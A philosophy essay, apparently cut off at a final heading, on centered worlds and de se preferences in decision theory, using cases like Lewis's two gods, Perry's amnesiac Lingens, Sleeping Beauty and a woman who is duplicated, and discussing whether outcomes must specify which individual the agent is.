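# Centered worlds and de se outcomes in choices by agents that can be copied or simulated

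## Worlds, outcomes and the agent's place in them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. It assigns a value to each outcome, weights those values by how likely the outcomes are, and recommends the act that does best. An outcome is usually a complete way the world could turn out. In ordinary life that is enough, because a full description of the world includes how things went for the agent, and she knows which person in it she is. But a world could contain several individuals who cannot tell which of them they are, because someone has copied them, erased their memories or simulated them. An agent in such a world can have a complete description of it and still not know whether she did well. Philosophers disagree about what she should believe and what she should do in that position.

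Suppose Anna falls asleep in a laboratory. Overnight, researchers make an exact duplicate of her, memories included. They leave the original in a room on the left of the corridor and the duplicate in an identical room on the right. Both women wake at eight. At noon the researchers will give $100 to the woman in the left room and nothing to the other. Both women know the whole arrangement, but neither can tell from what she sees, feels or remembers which room she is in.

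Suppose each woman gets a complete description of this world. She can learn from it that the original Anna is in the left room and ends up $100 richer, but not whether she herself gets the money. The case closely resembles Duplication, a case about a man named Al and his copy in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, but adds the payment.

### The parts of a decision problem

A formal decision problem starts with a list of acts the agent could perform and a list of states, which are conditions outside her control that matter to how things go. Each act combined with each state gives an outcome. The agent has a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, that is, a number for how much she values it. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works through the choice of whether to spend a year living on a boat. The boat is either seaworthy or it isn't, with a 50% chance of each.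 Life on a sound boat has utility 200, life on a leaky one 20, and staying at home 100 either way. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities weighted by the probabilities:

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

For the boat this comes to 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against 100 for staying home, so the boat wins.

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made this format standard, wanted an outcome to cover everything that might happen to the person. James Joyce later proposed a more precise test, which Thoma reports. An outcome is underspecified if there is some circumstance that would make the agent strictly prefer the outcome with it to the same outcome without it. By that test, "life on a boat, no storm damage" is underspecified, since most people would also care whether they had any money that year.

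Savage's wording assumes that we know who "the person" is, but the two-room case leaves that open. If Anna wants money for herself, then "and I am the one in the left room" is a circumstance she would strictly prefer. So on Joyce's test, even a complete world is underspecified as an outcome for her. This is strange, because the description is not missing any physical fact.

Adding detail to outcomes too freely can leave decision theory's rules with nothing to forbid, which is a reason for caution about writing the agent's location into every outcome whether or not she cares about it. Decision theory forbids preferring b to a, c to b, and then a to c. Thoma points out that an agent can avoid breaking this rule by splitting a into two outcomes, "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c". If agents can always do this, the rule forbids nothing. One remedy, due to John Broome,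 is to add rules about which differences it would be irrational to care about. Anyone who wants to include location in the outcomes therefore needs to explain why an agent may reasonably care where she is.

### Worlds with a marked individual

A possible world is a complete way things could be, described from no one's point of view. A center is an individual at a time within a possible world. A centered world is a possible world together with a center. Elga describes it as a "maximally specific predicament" for someone to be in, and writes it as a triple of world, individual and time. The two-room case has one possible world with many centers, including some for the researchers. Only two of them, the woman on the left at eight o'clock and the woman on the right at eight o'clock, fit what Anna knows when she wakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) repeats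 a comparison from the literature, in which the world is a map and the center is the "you are here" arrow.

The idea of a centered world goes back to W. V. Quine, who used a point in space and time as the center. In his example of a cat, the point was the center of gravity of its pineal gland. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, preferred to use an inhabitant of the world as the center, so that two cats in the same place at the same time could have different centers.

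Lewis also supplied the terms for these attitudes. A belief or desire is de dicto when its object is a way for the world to be, and de se when it is about oneself as oneself. "The woman in the left room gets $100" is de dicto, and both women believe it and are right. "I get $100" is de se. If both women believed it, one would be right and the other wrong, which can't happen with a claim about the world alone. "Anna gets $100" is also a claim about the world, and since both women remember being called Anna, neither can infer from it that she gets the money.

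Centered worlds can represent every claim that worlds can, because any claim about the world has a matching claim about oneself, namely that one lives in a world where it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls these matching claims "boring", since they hold for everyone in a world if they hold for anyone, and calls other claims about oneself "interesting". Lewis argued that all belief and desire is de se, with the de dicto kind as a special case.

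A lot of everyday uncertainty about location is really uncertainty about the world. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, gives the example of waking without an alarm and not knowing the time. The candidate times belong to different possible worlds, such as one in which the sleeper woke at seven and another in which she woke at nine, even though the question sounds like one about where she is in time. Adlam calls such uncertainty superficially self-locating, and calls it pure only when all the candidates lie in a single world.

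Small details can determine whether a case of self-locating uncertainty is pure. In one of Adlam's examples, experimenters copy a woman, destroy the original, and dye one copy's hair blue and the other's green. If the copies already know that the one on the far left has blue hair and the one on the far right has green, each can only wonder which of the two she is. But suppose one of the dyes stings the eyes, and nobody has told the copies which. A copy who wakes with sore eyes can now identify herself as "the one with sore eyes", and her question becomes whether the world is one where that person has blue hair or one where that person has green. Anna's uncertainty is pure. No lottery put her in one room or the other, which is why, as Adlam stresses, pure cases offer no physical process whose chances her beliefs could simply copy.

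### Beliefs about location, and values that depend on it

The question of whether an agent's beliefs must distinguish between centers in the same world is easily confused with the question of whether her values must. Elga makes a similar distinction when he says that what an agent in such a case ought to do depends on what he ought to believe and on how his beliefs and values together ought to guide him.

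The question about values has an exact form. Let u(w, c) be the utility of being at center c in world w. The agent's preferences are non-indexical when there is a function U of worlds alone such that

u(w, c) = U(w) for every center c in w.

They are indexical when this fails, which means that in at least one world two centers differ in value. With utility equal to dollars, the two-room world looks like this to three different Annas:

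| What Anna wants | u(w, left) | u(w, right) | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for herself | 100 | 0 | indexical |
| As much money as possible for the two women together | 100 | 100 | non-indexical |
| Money for the original Anna, whichever woman she herself is | 100 | 100 | non-indexical |

Someone with no copies has little reason to distinguish wanting money for herself from wanting money for the person with her name and history. Duplication gives her a reason, because her copy shares that name and history. Only the desire for money for herself needs a center.

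The two selfish women share the same function u but disagree about which worlds are better, because each evaluates u at her own center. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares this to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but have different preferences. Neither nationalist doubts where he lives, so values can depend on the center even when the agent is certain about it.

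An agent can also need centers for her beliefs but not for her values. In a variant of the case, Anna cares only about a certain hospital, and the researchers no longer pay either woman. Each room has a lever. Pushing it up in the left room or down in the right room sends the hospital $50, and the wrong push does nothing. If the women cannot tell the rooms apart and both push the same way, only one push is correct and the hospital receives $50. Now suppose a sign lights up in each room, reading "left" in the left room and "right" in the right room, as both women knew it would. Each then pushes the correct way, and the hospital receives $100.

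Each woman learned where she is but nothing new about what the world contains, and that knowledge was worth $50 to the hospital. Anna never cared which room was hers, because her utility is the hospital's income, which is the same at both centers. She needs to know which center she occupies to predict what a push would do, but not to judge how much the result is worth.

Lewis thought that decision theory would have to change "very little" to accommodate all this. It would replace the space of worlds with the space of centered worlds, assign probabilities and utilities to the points of that new space, and otherwise stay the same. That is fair with respect to the formula for expected utility. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, objected that at least one new question arises, about how a rational agent should revise her beliefs as time passes.

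### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The problem in Elga's title has become the standard test case. Researchers put a woman, Sleeping Beauty, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the protocol in advance. When she wakes, nobody tells her what day it is, and every waking feels the same from the inside. The question Elga put was how strongly she should believe, on first waking, that the coin landed heads. (Halfers answer 1/2 and thirders 1/3.)

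Beauty could be at any of three centers: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If she wonders which of the two Mondays this is, she is wondering how the coin landed, which is a fact about the world. The two wakings after tails happen in the same world, so wondering which of them this is concerns only her place in time. They are stages of one woman's life, but she can no more tell which stage she is at than the pair in the laboratory can tell which of the two they are.

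The incubator variant has no sleeper. In Armstrong's version, a coin toss creates one person in a room if it lands heads, or two copies in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Bostrom (2002) described the original incubator in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, where tails creates one man and heads creates two. The men also have beards of different colors, which they cannot see until the lights come on. Armstrong's version is easier to compare with Sleeping Beauty because in both, heads means one candidate and tails means two.

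The main difference between the incubator and Sleeping Beauty is that Beauty existed on Sunday, when she knew exactly where she was and could plan for all her later wakings. The people in the incubator had no earlier time when they could do this. They also have less obvious reason to care about each other. Armstrong remarks that it isn't self-evident that Beauty on Monday would give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday self could have three, and that it is even less self-evident that a person would do this for an identical stranger.

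### When copies decide alike

Exact copies facing the same choice will presumably choose the same way. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about whether an agent may take this into account. Evidential decision theory values an act by what the agent should expect on learning that she has done it, so it uses the probability of each state given the act. Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about, so the act can change the probability of a state only if it influences that state.

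The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the split with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins who know they think alike. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The two rooms can be used for a version with numbers. Each woman has a button that sends $30 to the other room if she presses it. If she leaves it alone, she gets $10. Each wants money only for herself.

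If Anna follows evidential decision theory, she reasons that if she presses, her copy has pressed too and she gets $30, whereas if she doesn't, neither has her copy and she gets $10. So she presses. If she follows causal decision theory, she reasons that her choice can't affect what her copy does. Let q be the probability that her copy presses. Then pressing is worth 30q and not pressing is worth 30q + 10, which is $10 better whatever q is. She doesn't press, and neither does her copy, so they get $10 each.

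The encyclopedia's entry defends the causal answer on the ground that pressing is a sign of a good result but does nothing to produce one. Critics usually object that agents who reason this way end up poorer, and defenders usually reply that some situations reward irrationality. The disagreement also depends on what the women want. If both cared about their joint total, the two theories would agree, because pressing would raise that total by $20 whatever the other woman did.

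Beauty is in the same position as these women whenever someone offers her a bet. If the coin landed tails, she will almost certainly give the same answer on Monday and Tuesday. As Armstrong describes the two theories, she should ignore her answer at the other waking under causal decision theory and take it into account under evidential decision theory. So even if Beauty has decided how likely heads is, she may not know whether to take the bet.

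## Why an outcome may have to say who the agent is

The two-room case suggests that a complete description of a world can leave out something Anna cares about. The philosophers who first argued for this were asking what the object of a desire is, not thinking about duplicated people. One of their first examples was Quine's cat.

Suppose that wanting something means favoring a set of possible worlds. A cat being chased by a dog then wants the worlds where it is on a roof and fears the worlds where the dog has it. But in some possible worlds, one cat just like this one is on a roof and another is in a dog's jaws. Such a world seems to belong to both sets. We can remove the conflict by using centered worlds, each of which is a possible world with one individual marked as its center. The cat wants the world centered on the safe cat and fears the same world centered on the caught one, and no centered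 world belongs to both sets because each has only one cat at its center.

Lewis reports that Quine did not adopt this theory in the end. Quine preferred to take patterns of sensory stimulation as the objects of simple attitudes, like a cat's, and pieces of language as the objects of more sophisticated ones. The argument also depends on there being no fact about which of the two cats is this very cat. If there is such a fact, it settles whether the world belongs with the ones the cat wants or the ones it fears, and a center adds nothing. Lewis's own argument is harder to answer, because his agents already know every fact about their world.

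### Two gods who want the same world

Lewis describes two gods who live in the same world and know exactly which world it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell which mountain they are looking from. If one of them found out which god he was, he would know more, but he would not have learned a new fact about the world, because he already knew every such fact.

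That is a claim about knowledge, and it doesn't follow that desires work the same way. Perhaps everyone who wants something for himself also wants the world to be a certain way, and this second desire is enough to explain his choices. To test this, Lewis supposes that the gods find their world very good and want exactly that world and no other, but neither much cares which god he is. If one of them then starts to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he wants more than he did before, even though he already wanted every fact about the world to be as it is.

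In terms of the utilities u(w, c), he now assigns a higher number to being on the tallest mountain than to being on the coldest, within the same world w. The example doesn't show that he ought to. Before the change, both gods had non-indexical preferences, and a ranking of worlds captured everything they wanted. So Lewis has shown that a coherent agent can have preferences that no ranking of worlds captures, but not that every agent has them.

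Ordinary people have such preferences all the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A wants to lead and B wants to follow. They want different things and will behave differently, but both favor the same worlds, namely those where A leads and B follows. Lewis compares a crusader who wants a world without avoidable misery to a snob who wants to live in a better part of town. On his view both want to be somewhere, the crusader in a good region of the space of possible worlds and the snob in a good region of ordinary space. (Daniel Nolan objects that people also have desires about worlds in which they do not exist.)

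### Lingens and the eight cases

Unlike the gods and the cat, Rudolf Lingens has a decision to make. In an example by the philosopher John Perry, Lingens is an amnesiac lost in the library at Stanford. He can read a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library without realizing that he is the subject of the biography or that he is in that library.

Lingens wants to find his way out, but this desire is not simply a preference for some worlds over others. In some worlds, several lost amnesiacs fit everything he knows about himself, and some of them get out while others stay lost. Lewis calls them winners and losers. If Lingens lives in such a world, he wants to be one of its winners rather than one of its losers, so he neither likes nor dislikes the world as a whole.

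Lewis then gives him a choice. Lingens has narrowed things down to two possibilities. He may be on the sixth floor of the main library at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a low floor in the stacks of Widener, Harvard's library, where the way out is up. The books tell him that there is an amnesiac lost in each place, and he has worked out that he is one of the two. He must go down or up, and so must the other man. That makes eight cases. With one kind of world to a row, they look like this:

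| What the two men do | He is the Stanford amnesiac | He is the Widener amnesiac |
|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Case 1: good | Case 3: bad |
| Stanford man up, Widener man down | Case 2: bad | Case 4: bad |
| Stanford man down, Widener man up | Case 5: good | Case 7: good |
| Both go up | Case 6: bad | Case 8: good |

Cases 1 and 3 belong to the same world, where both men go down. The Stanford man gets out and the Widener man goes deeper into the stacks. Lewis remarks that the good case and the bad one are about 3,000 miles apart in the same world. Cases 6 and 8 also share a world, but there the Widener man is the one who gets out. No single value could be right for the world in either of these two rows, because Lingens would be pleased to be one of its amnesiacs and sorry to be the other.

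His options also separate cases that are in the same row. If he goes down, he is in case 1, 3, 4 or 5, and if he goes up, he is in case 2, 6, 7 or 8. In the second row, a complete description of the world includes the fact that the Stanford man went up and the Widener man went down, but not which way Lingens went, because that depends on which man he is. So "I go down", like "I get out", is not a fact about the world alone.

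Lewis's version of decision theory takes these eight cases as its outcomes and otherwise runs as usual. The agent's degree of belief in something is the total probability of the centered worlds where it holds. The value of an act is the average utility of the centered worlds where the agent performs it, weighted by probability:

V(A) = Σ P(w, c | A) · u(w, c)

Say that getting out is worth 1 to Lingens and staying lost is worth 0. Let p be his credence that he is the Stanford amnesiac, and let d be the probability that the other man goes down, whichever library that man is in and whatever Lingens does. Going down succeeds in cases 1 and 5:

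V(down) = p·d + p·(1 − d) = p

Going up succeeds in cases 7 and 8:

V(up) = (1 − p)·d + (1 − p)·(1 − d) = 1 − p

So Lingens should go down if he thinks it more likely than not that he is at Stanford. What the other man does doesn't affect the comparison, and evidential and causal decision theory agree on this choice. Here p works like any other probability, and the calculation would be the same if Lingens recognized the library but were unsure which way the stairs went.

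The change is bigger than Lewis first thought when we consider an agent over time, as he conceded in a 1996 footnote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor who has a meeting at noon and is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, never lowers a certainty, so if he followed it he would never come to believe that it was time to go. Utilities raise a similar problem. Decision theories usually hold them fixed, but someone who would rather deal with a problem tomorrow than today may need a rule for how her utilities should change when tomorrow arrives.

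Lewis describes a desire of this kind. He is working through graduate admissions, and he knows that next Wednesday evening he will sit by the fire and be glad that they are over. The world contains the same chore at the same hours whether he considers it before or after, so on Wednesday he will be glad that he is located after it.

### Caring about a named man

The table assumes that Lingens wants to get out himself. He might have other aims, and some of them would make centered outcomes unnecessary.

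Suppose the agent has read the biography and come to care about its subject. He knows that Rudolf Lingens is the Stanford amnesiac, and he wants Lingens to get out, whether or not he is Lingens himself. The value of an outcome now depends only on the row, whoever the agent is. It is 1 in the rows where the Stanford man goes down and 0 in the other two.

Wanting to get out himself and wanting Rudolf Lingens to get out are different preferences, because they can lead to different choices. Let p be 0.3, so that he thinks he is probably in Widener. If he wants to get out himself, he should go up, which has a 70% chance of success. If he wants Lingens to get out, he should go down. If he is the man in Widener, his own movements make no difference to Lingens, and if he is Lingens, only going down helps. Compared with going up, going down therefore raises the probability that Lingens gets out by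 p, which is 0.3 here, whatever he expects the other man to do.

He might instead want as many amnesiacs as possible to get out. The rows are then worth 1, 0, 2 and 1, again with no center needed. This time he makes the same choice as when he cared only for himself. If his own movement tells him nothing about the other man's, going down is better than going up by p − (1 − p) on either preference, so his choice would not reveal which one he had. But if he later learned that both men had gone down, he would know that one man had escaped, which would tell him how good the outcome was if he cared about the number of escapes, but not if he cared only about his own.

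Whether an agent in Lingens's position must have centered outcomes depends on what he wants, so Lewis's table does not prove that he must. But every version of the calculation uses p, his credence about who he is. Even an amnesiac who cares only about Rudolf Lingens needs centers to connect "I go down" to the man who moves, just as Anna needed them to work the hospital's lever.

Who the agent is matters even to people who know exactly where they are. Schwarz's *Stalnaker on self-location II* describes two people who want to meet. Both know that to do so, one of them has to turn left and the other right. They have the same beliefs about the world and the same desire that the two of them meet, yet one should turn left and the other right. The only relevant difference between them is which of the two each takes herself to be.

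### Whether the gods really know their world

The case of the gods depends on the claim that they know everything about the world and still lack some knowledge. Haecceitists can deny this, because they hold that two worlds can be alike in every quality and differ only in which individual is where. Call the gods' world W, and let V be a world exactly like it except that the gods have traded places. A haecceitist may say that a god who doesn't know which mountain he is on doesn't know whether his world is W or V, so what he lacks is knowledge about the world.

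Lewis replies by granting the extra world. Even if the god on the tallest mountain knows that his world is W and not V, there are two mountains in W, and for all he knows he could be on either. When he says "I am on the tallest mountain", his sentence expresses something true in W and false in V. Lewis accepts that he knows this truth, since he knows everything that is true in W. But if the other god said the same words, they would express something different, which is false in W. The first god doesn't know which god he is, so he doesn't know which of these two claims his own sentence expresses.

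Lewis gave this answer for knowledge, but it also applies to desire. A haecceitist could say that wanting to be the god on the tallest mountain means preferring W to V. That would be right for the god who is on the tallest mountain in W. The other god, with the same desire, would have to prefer V to W, because he is on the tallest mountain in V. A god who does not know which of them he is could not tell which ranking was his.

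Robert Stalnaker gives a more systematic account, on which someone who doesn't know where she is always lacks some ordinary, uncentered fact about the world. Weber explains in *Indexical Beliefs and Communication* that Stalnaker wants to preserve a simple model of communication, in which the speaker passes on the very thing she believes. Schwarz applies the view to Sleeping Beauty. On Monday Beauty wonders what day it is. She may have an exactly similar thought on Tuesday, but it will be a different thought, just as two identical coins are different coins. So there are worlds in which this particular thought occurs on Monday and worlds in which it occurs on Tuesday, and she doesn't know which kind she is in.

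*Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* states the view as a formal constraint: each world compatible with an agent's beliefs at a given center contains exactly one center she might occupy. Such a model can still represent Lingens. Suppose he feels hungry but can't rule out that he is Perry. In one world compatible with his beliefs, he is at the center and is hungry. In another, Perry is at the center and is hungry, while Lingens has eaten. Lingens then knows that he himself is hungry but doesn't know that Lingens is. The model can't represent Lewis's gods, however, because that would require one world with two centers that a god might occupy.

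If Stalnaker is right, decision theory can use worlds as outcomes. Each world an agent considers possible would have only one place for her, so one value per world would be enough. Anna would be unsure whether she was in a world where this very thought of hers was occurring in the left room, which is worth $100 to her, or one where it was occurring in the right room, which is worth nothing. We would still need the center to work out those values, because each is the world's value to the woman having the thought.

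Schwarz argues that Stalnaker's constraint, which allows an agent only one center per world, has unacceptable consequences. He imagines two ideally rational agents, A and B, who share a world and start with no information at all. They learn until they know everything, including which of them they are. At the end, A has one possibility left, their world with herself at the center, and B has the same world centered on B. Under the constraint, A can never have considered both possibilities. Before she had any evidence, she must already have known that if the world was like this, then she was A. Schwarz finds this plainly wrong, and A does seem to have had no way to learn it. The constraint also leaves unexplained why the two people who want to meet turn different ways. Stalnaker keeps centers in his theory to link a believer to the worlds she believes in, but according to Schwarz he barely discusses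 how these links would guide action.

### Whether "I" is special

A more sweeping objection is that Lewis and Perry noticed something real but mistook it for a fact about the first person. Perry's best-known example is a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack, until he realizes that he is that person. He stops and straightens the sack in his own cart. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so his new belief, "I am making a mess", seems to explain why he stops.

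Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever answer with a shopper who is looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess, and who keeps walking past Superman. When she learns that Superman is Clark Kent, she stops looking and tells Superman to clean up. Her new belief explains her behavior just as well as Perry's new belief explained his, even though hers isn't about herself. Both stories look like examples of Frege's puzzle, in which someone believes something about an object under one name but not under another, as people once did with Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for Venus. On this view, the gods are in the same position. The god on the tallest mountain knows that the god on the tallest mountain is there, but doesn't know that he himself is.

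The sceptics differ in what they deny. Stokke distinguishes the claim that intentional action requires thoughts about oneself as oneself from the claim that such thoughts require a new theory of attitudes. Magidor, in an abstract for the *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, attacks the second claim, and in particular Lewis's move from possible worlds to centered ones. Morgan (2023) illustrates the sceptics' position with mammals native to Wyoming or France. These animals have important things in common, but only the things that all mammals share. Thoughts about oneself might likewise have in common only what all thoughts share.

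In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Ninan defends the special status of these thoughts but concedes that most of the famous examples, including the gods, don't establish it. He argues for it instead with a case in which a bear chases one of two hikers. Both believe that the hiker being chased will be mauled unless he curls up into a ball, and both want him not to be mauled. He curls up, and his companion calls for help. One natural principle is that people who agree about how things are, and about how they should turn out, have the same beliefs and desires. Another is that people with the same beliefs and desires will, other things being equal, do the same thing. The two principles conflict here because the hikers agree on everything relevant but do different things.

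Cappelen and Dever can reply that other things are not equal, because the hikers have different abilities. Only Ninan can perform the action of Ninan's curling up. Ninan answers that curling up is also an action, which both hikers can perform and only one does. The Superman case has no obvious counterpart to this. It depends on one person's failure to recognize someone, whereas each hiker knows who everyone is.

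Cappelen and Dever also have a positive account of action, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Inessential Indexical*. In their view, every agent has an inventory of actions she can perform. She acts when the content of an intention matches something in the inventory, and otherwise nothing happens. She doesn't have to think of herself or notice the match. The reviewer objects that this leaves out deliberation, in which people compare several things they could do, and that it is strange to speak of intending to perform someone else's action.

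Lingens is a problem for this account too. Suppose a match depends only on whom the intention is about, and Lingens intends that the Stanford amnesiac go down and that the Widener amnesiac go up. Whichever intention was about him would match his inventory, and he would walk out of either library without finding out where he was. Real people can't do this. If the match also depends on how he thinks of the man, then whether Lingens's legs move depends on which way he thinks of him, which is close to what Perry and Lewis were saying.

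Even if the sceptics are right about belief, worlds may not be detailed enough to serve as outcomes. Suppose "I get out" and "Lingens gets out" differ only as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" do. They can still hold in exactly the same worlds, so someone who wanted the first and not the second would need outcomes with more detail than a world provides. The dispute would then be over whether centers are the right kind of detail. In favor of centers, Torres et al. argue that Frege's puzzle and thoughts about oneself challenge different assumptions. Frege's puzzle challenges the assumption that what a thought refers to settles its content, while thoughts about oneself challenge the assumption that contents can be both shared between people and true or false for everyone alike.

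Cases like the bear also have the advantage of being ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that stories about people who don't know who they are have to be very odd, because a normal person can nearly always describe herself in a way that fits nobody else. Some philosophers distrust intuitions about such odd cases. This objection is weaker for copies, because a copy really does lack a description of herself that she knows fits only her.

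### Taking the best chair

A related problem arises in economics even when agents know who they are. Amartya Sen describes a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host made him sit in the most comfortable chair, but who won't rush over and take it himself. He may also refuse to pick the last mango from a basket but be glad if someone forces it on him. Sen concludes that preferences can depend on who does the choosing, and he proposes separate preference rankings for when the guest chooses and when someone else does.

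Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se*, would rather keep a single ranking and put the difference into what the guest prefers. Part of this needs no centers, because "Sen takes the chair" and "the host gives Sen the chair" describe different courses of events and so already hold in different worlds. The two outcomes differ if they include how the guest came to be in the chair, and not just that he is in it.

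Ferrante turns to Lewis for the rest. He asks how Sen might feel about three descriptions, "I take the chair", "Amartya Sen takes the chair" and "the 1998 Nobel prize winner in economics takes the chair". All three describe the same event, since Sen won that prize. Ferrante suggests that Sen would clearly prefer the third to the first, and that his feelings about the second are harder to guess. He offers this as common sense, without data on how people respond.

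The comparison with the prizewinner is a poor test of whether outcomes need centers. If Sen is certain that he won the prize, then "I take the chair" and "the prizewinner takes the chair" are true at the same centered worlds among those he thinks possible, so centers cannot explain why he would prefer one to the other. If the third description appeals to him because somebody else might have won, the difference is between worlds rather than between centers within one world.

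De se outcomes can describe what polite guests have in common, which is that none of them wants to be the one who grabs the best chair. Like the two selfish women in the laboratory, the guests can share one utility function over centered worlds and still disagree about which uncentered worlds are better. Their shared function gives a low value to any centered world whose center grabs the chair.

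## Outcomes with no agent in them, or with several

A centered world marks exactly one individual as the agent, which works when the agent exists and is one person, like a party guest or a lost amnesiac. But people also care about how things go in worlds where they never exist, and someone about to be copied is choosing a future in which two people will remember being her.

### Worlds without the agent

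If all desire is de se, as Lewis held, then wanting a world without avoidable suffering is wanting to be someone who lives in such a world. In *Selfless Desires*, Nolan (2005) objects that these are different desires. He would rather his parents had stayed together, happy and childless, than been tortured to death by kidnappers six months before his conception, though he exists in neither world. Both worlds have centers, since other people live in them, but the value at one of those centers is the value of being that person, not the value to Nolan of the world without him.

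The function u(w, c) cannot distinguish Lewis's crusader, who wants there to be no avoidable suffering, from someone who merely wants not to live in a world that contains it, an attitude Nolan calls "cosmic squeamishness". Let S be a world full of avoidable suffering. Both people give a low value to being anyone in S, and both value all the centers in S alike, so both have non-indexical preferences as defined earlier. They disagree only about S without themselves in it, and u(w, c) assigns no value to that case.

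Nolan's character Sadsack presents an even more awkward case, because he wants most of all never to have existed. Lewis represents a desire by the set of possible individuals who have what the person wants, and every possible individual exists in his own world. The set is therefore empty, as it would be if Sadsack wanted something impossible, but there are many possible worlds without him.

A Lewisian can reply that none of this matters for decisions. Anyone who is making a choice already exists and knows it, so she exists in every outcome she could bring about. Her opinions about worlds in which she doesn't exist therefore never affect what she does.

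Nolan grants that Lewis's model will do for some purposes, but he thinks the other worlds sometimes matter. Someone who wants the Axis powers to have lost the Second World War may expect to react differently to a novel in which they win than she would if she only wanted to live in a world where they lost, and this could affect whether she reads it. Nolan also guesses that a person who only wants to live in a world without poverty would be quicker to accept an offer never to meet a poor person than someone who wants there to be no poverty. He calls this a hunch about which desires tend to go together, and it can't be more than that, because a person who accepted the offer would still live in a world with just as much poverty.

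Nolan's better examples involve people with strange beliefs. A charlatan claims to have a time machine that can erase Sadsack from history, and Sadsack pays him. A humanitarian hallucinates that God will give her a prize if she agrees never to have existed. She will care whether the prize is universal happiness or an Axis victory, and we can't explain why if her utilities cover only worlds that contain her. Nolan allows that such people may be irrational. So the Lewisian reply seems right about clear-headed agents making ordinary choices, but it leaves Lewis without a full account of what people want.

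Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, raises the same problem and extends it to belief. Suppose an argument convinces someone that he doesn't exist. He is wrong, but there are worlds in which what he believes would be true, and a Lewis-style theory can't pick them out. Turner thinks the theory can be saved if we stop assuming that a world can satisfy Sadsack's desire only if Sadsack is there to have the property he wants, and instead judge the world from outside. Combining Sadsack with "x does not exist" gives the claim that Sadsack does not exist, which is true of many worlds. Combining anyone with "there is world peace" gives the same claim, so a peaceful world satisfies the wish whether or not the wisher exists there.

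Decision theory could make a similar repair by adding uncentered points to its space of outcomes. For each world w that lacks the agent, let (w, ∅) stand for w with no center marked. Let G be a world without avoidable suffering, and consider versions of S and G with and without the person whose preferences these are:

| | Living in S | S without her | Living in G | G without her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
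| Crusader | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Squeamish person | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two now have different utilities. The extra points also give Sadsack something possible to want.

The repair gives up Lewis's unified theory, because an uncentered point is not a way for anyone to be, and so some desires are no longer about what one is like. We also have to say which worlds the agent is missing from. Suppose Sadsack's parents had a son a day later than they actually did, and he grew up much like Sadsack. We would have to decide whether that is a world without Sadsack. Centered worlds let us avoid such questions, since we only had to ask how Sadsack would like being each of the people there. Even if there is an answer, the agent may not know it. If Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, wishes he had never been born, which worlds would satisfy his wish depends on which amnesiac he is.

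There is also a technical problem. A rational agent is presumably certain that she exists, so she gives every uncentered point a credence of zero. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, a proposition with zero credence has no defined desirability. Nolan thinks a small change to how conditional probability is treated would fix this. Even so, we could never infer the values of these points from a clear-headed agent's choices, and would have to rely on what she said and what she regretted.

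### A choice made before copying

Copying raises the opposite problem. Suppose the researchers ask Anna for her consent the evening before. If she declines, she goes home to a life worth 5. If she accepts, they copy her overnight, and one of the two women who wake will have a life worth 10 and the other a life worth −4. The numbers measure how good each life is from then on for the woman who lives it, where 0 is a life that is no better or worse for her than no life at all.

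Anna has no doubt about who or when she is. There is one of her, it is evening, and she knows exactly what the researchers will do. So the outcome of accepting is a centered world in good order, with Anna on that evening as its center. What she lacks is a number to give it. If she is selfish, the number should measure how things go for her, and from the next morning there are two women whose lives might count. The ranking of her options depends on how she counts them:

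| How Anna values being copied | Value | Against 5 for declining |
|---|---|---|
| Add up both lives | 10 − 4 = 6 | accept |
| Average them | (10 − 4)/2 = 3 | decline |
| Follow her original body, if it gets the good life | 10 | accept |
| Follow her original body, if it gets the bad life | −4 | decline |
| Give weight a to the good life and 1 − a to the bad one | 14a − 4 | accept if a is above 9/14 |

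Where we put zero can change Anna's choice if she adds up her successors' lives, but not if she averages them. If we subtract 2 from the value of every life, declining is worth 3 and the two successors get 8 and −6. The average falls to 1, so she still declines by that rule, but the sum falls to 2, so she now declines by that rule too. In ordinary expected utility theory, shifting every number by the same amount doesn't change which option is best. Anyone who adds up successors' lives therefore needs a real zero, set at the value of a life that it makes no difference to add.

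### What matters in survival

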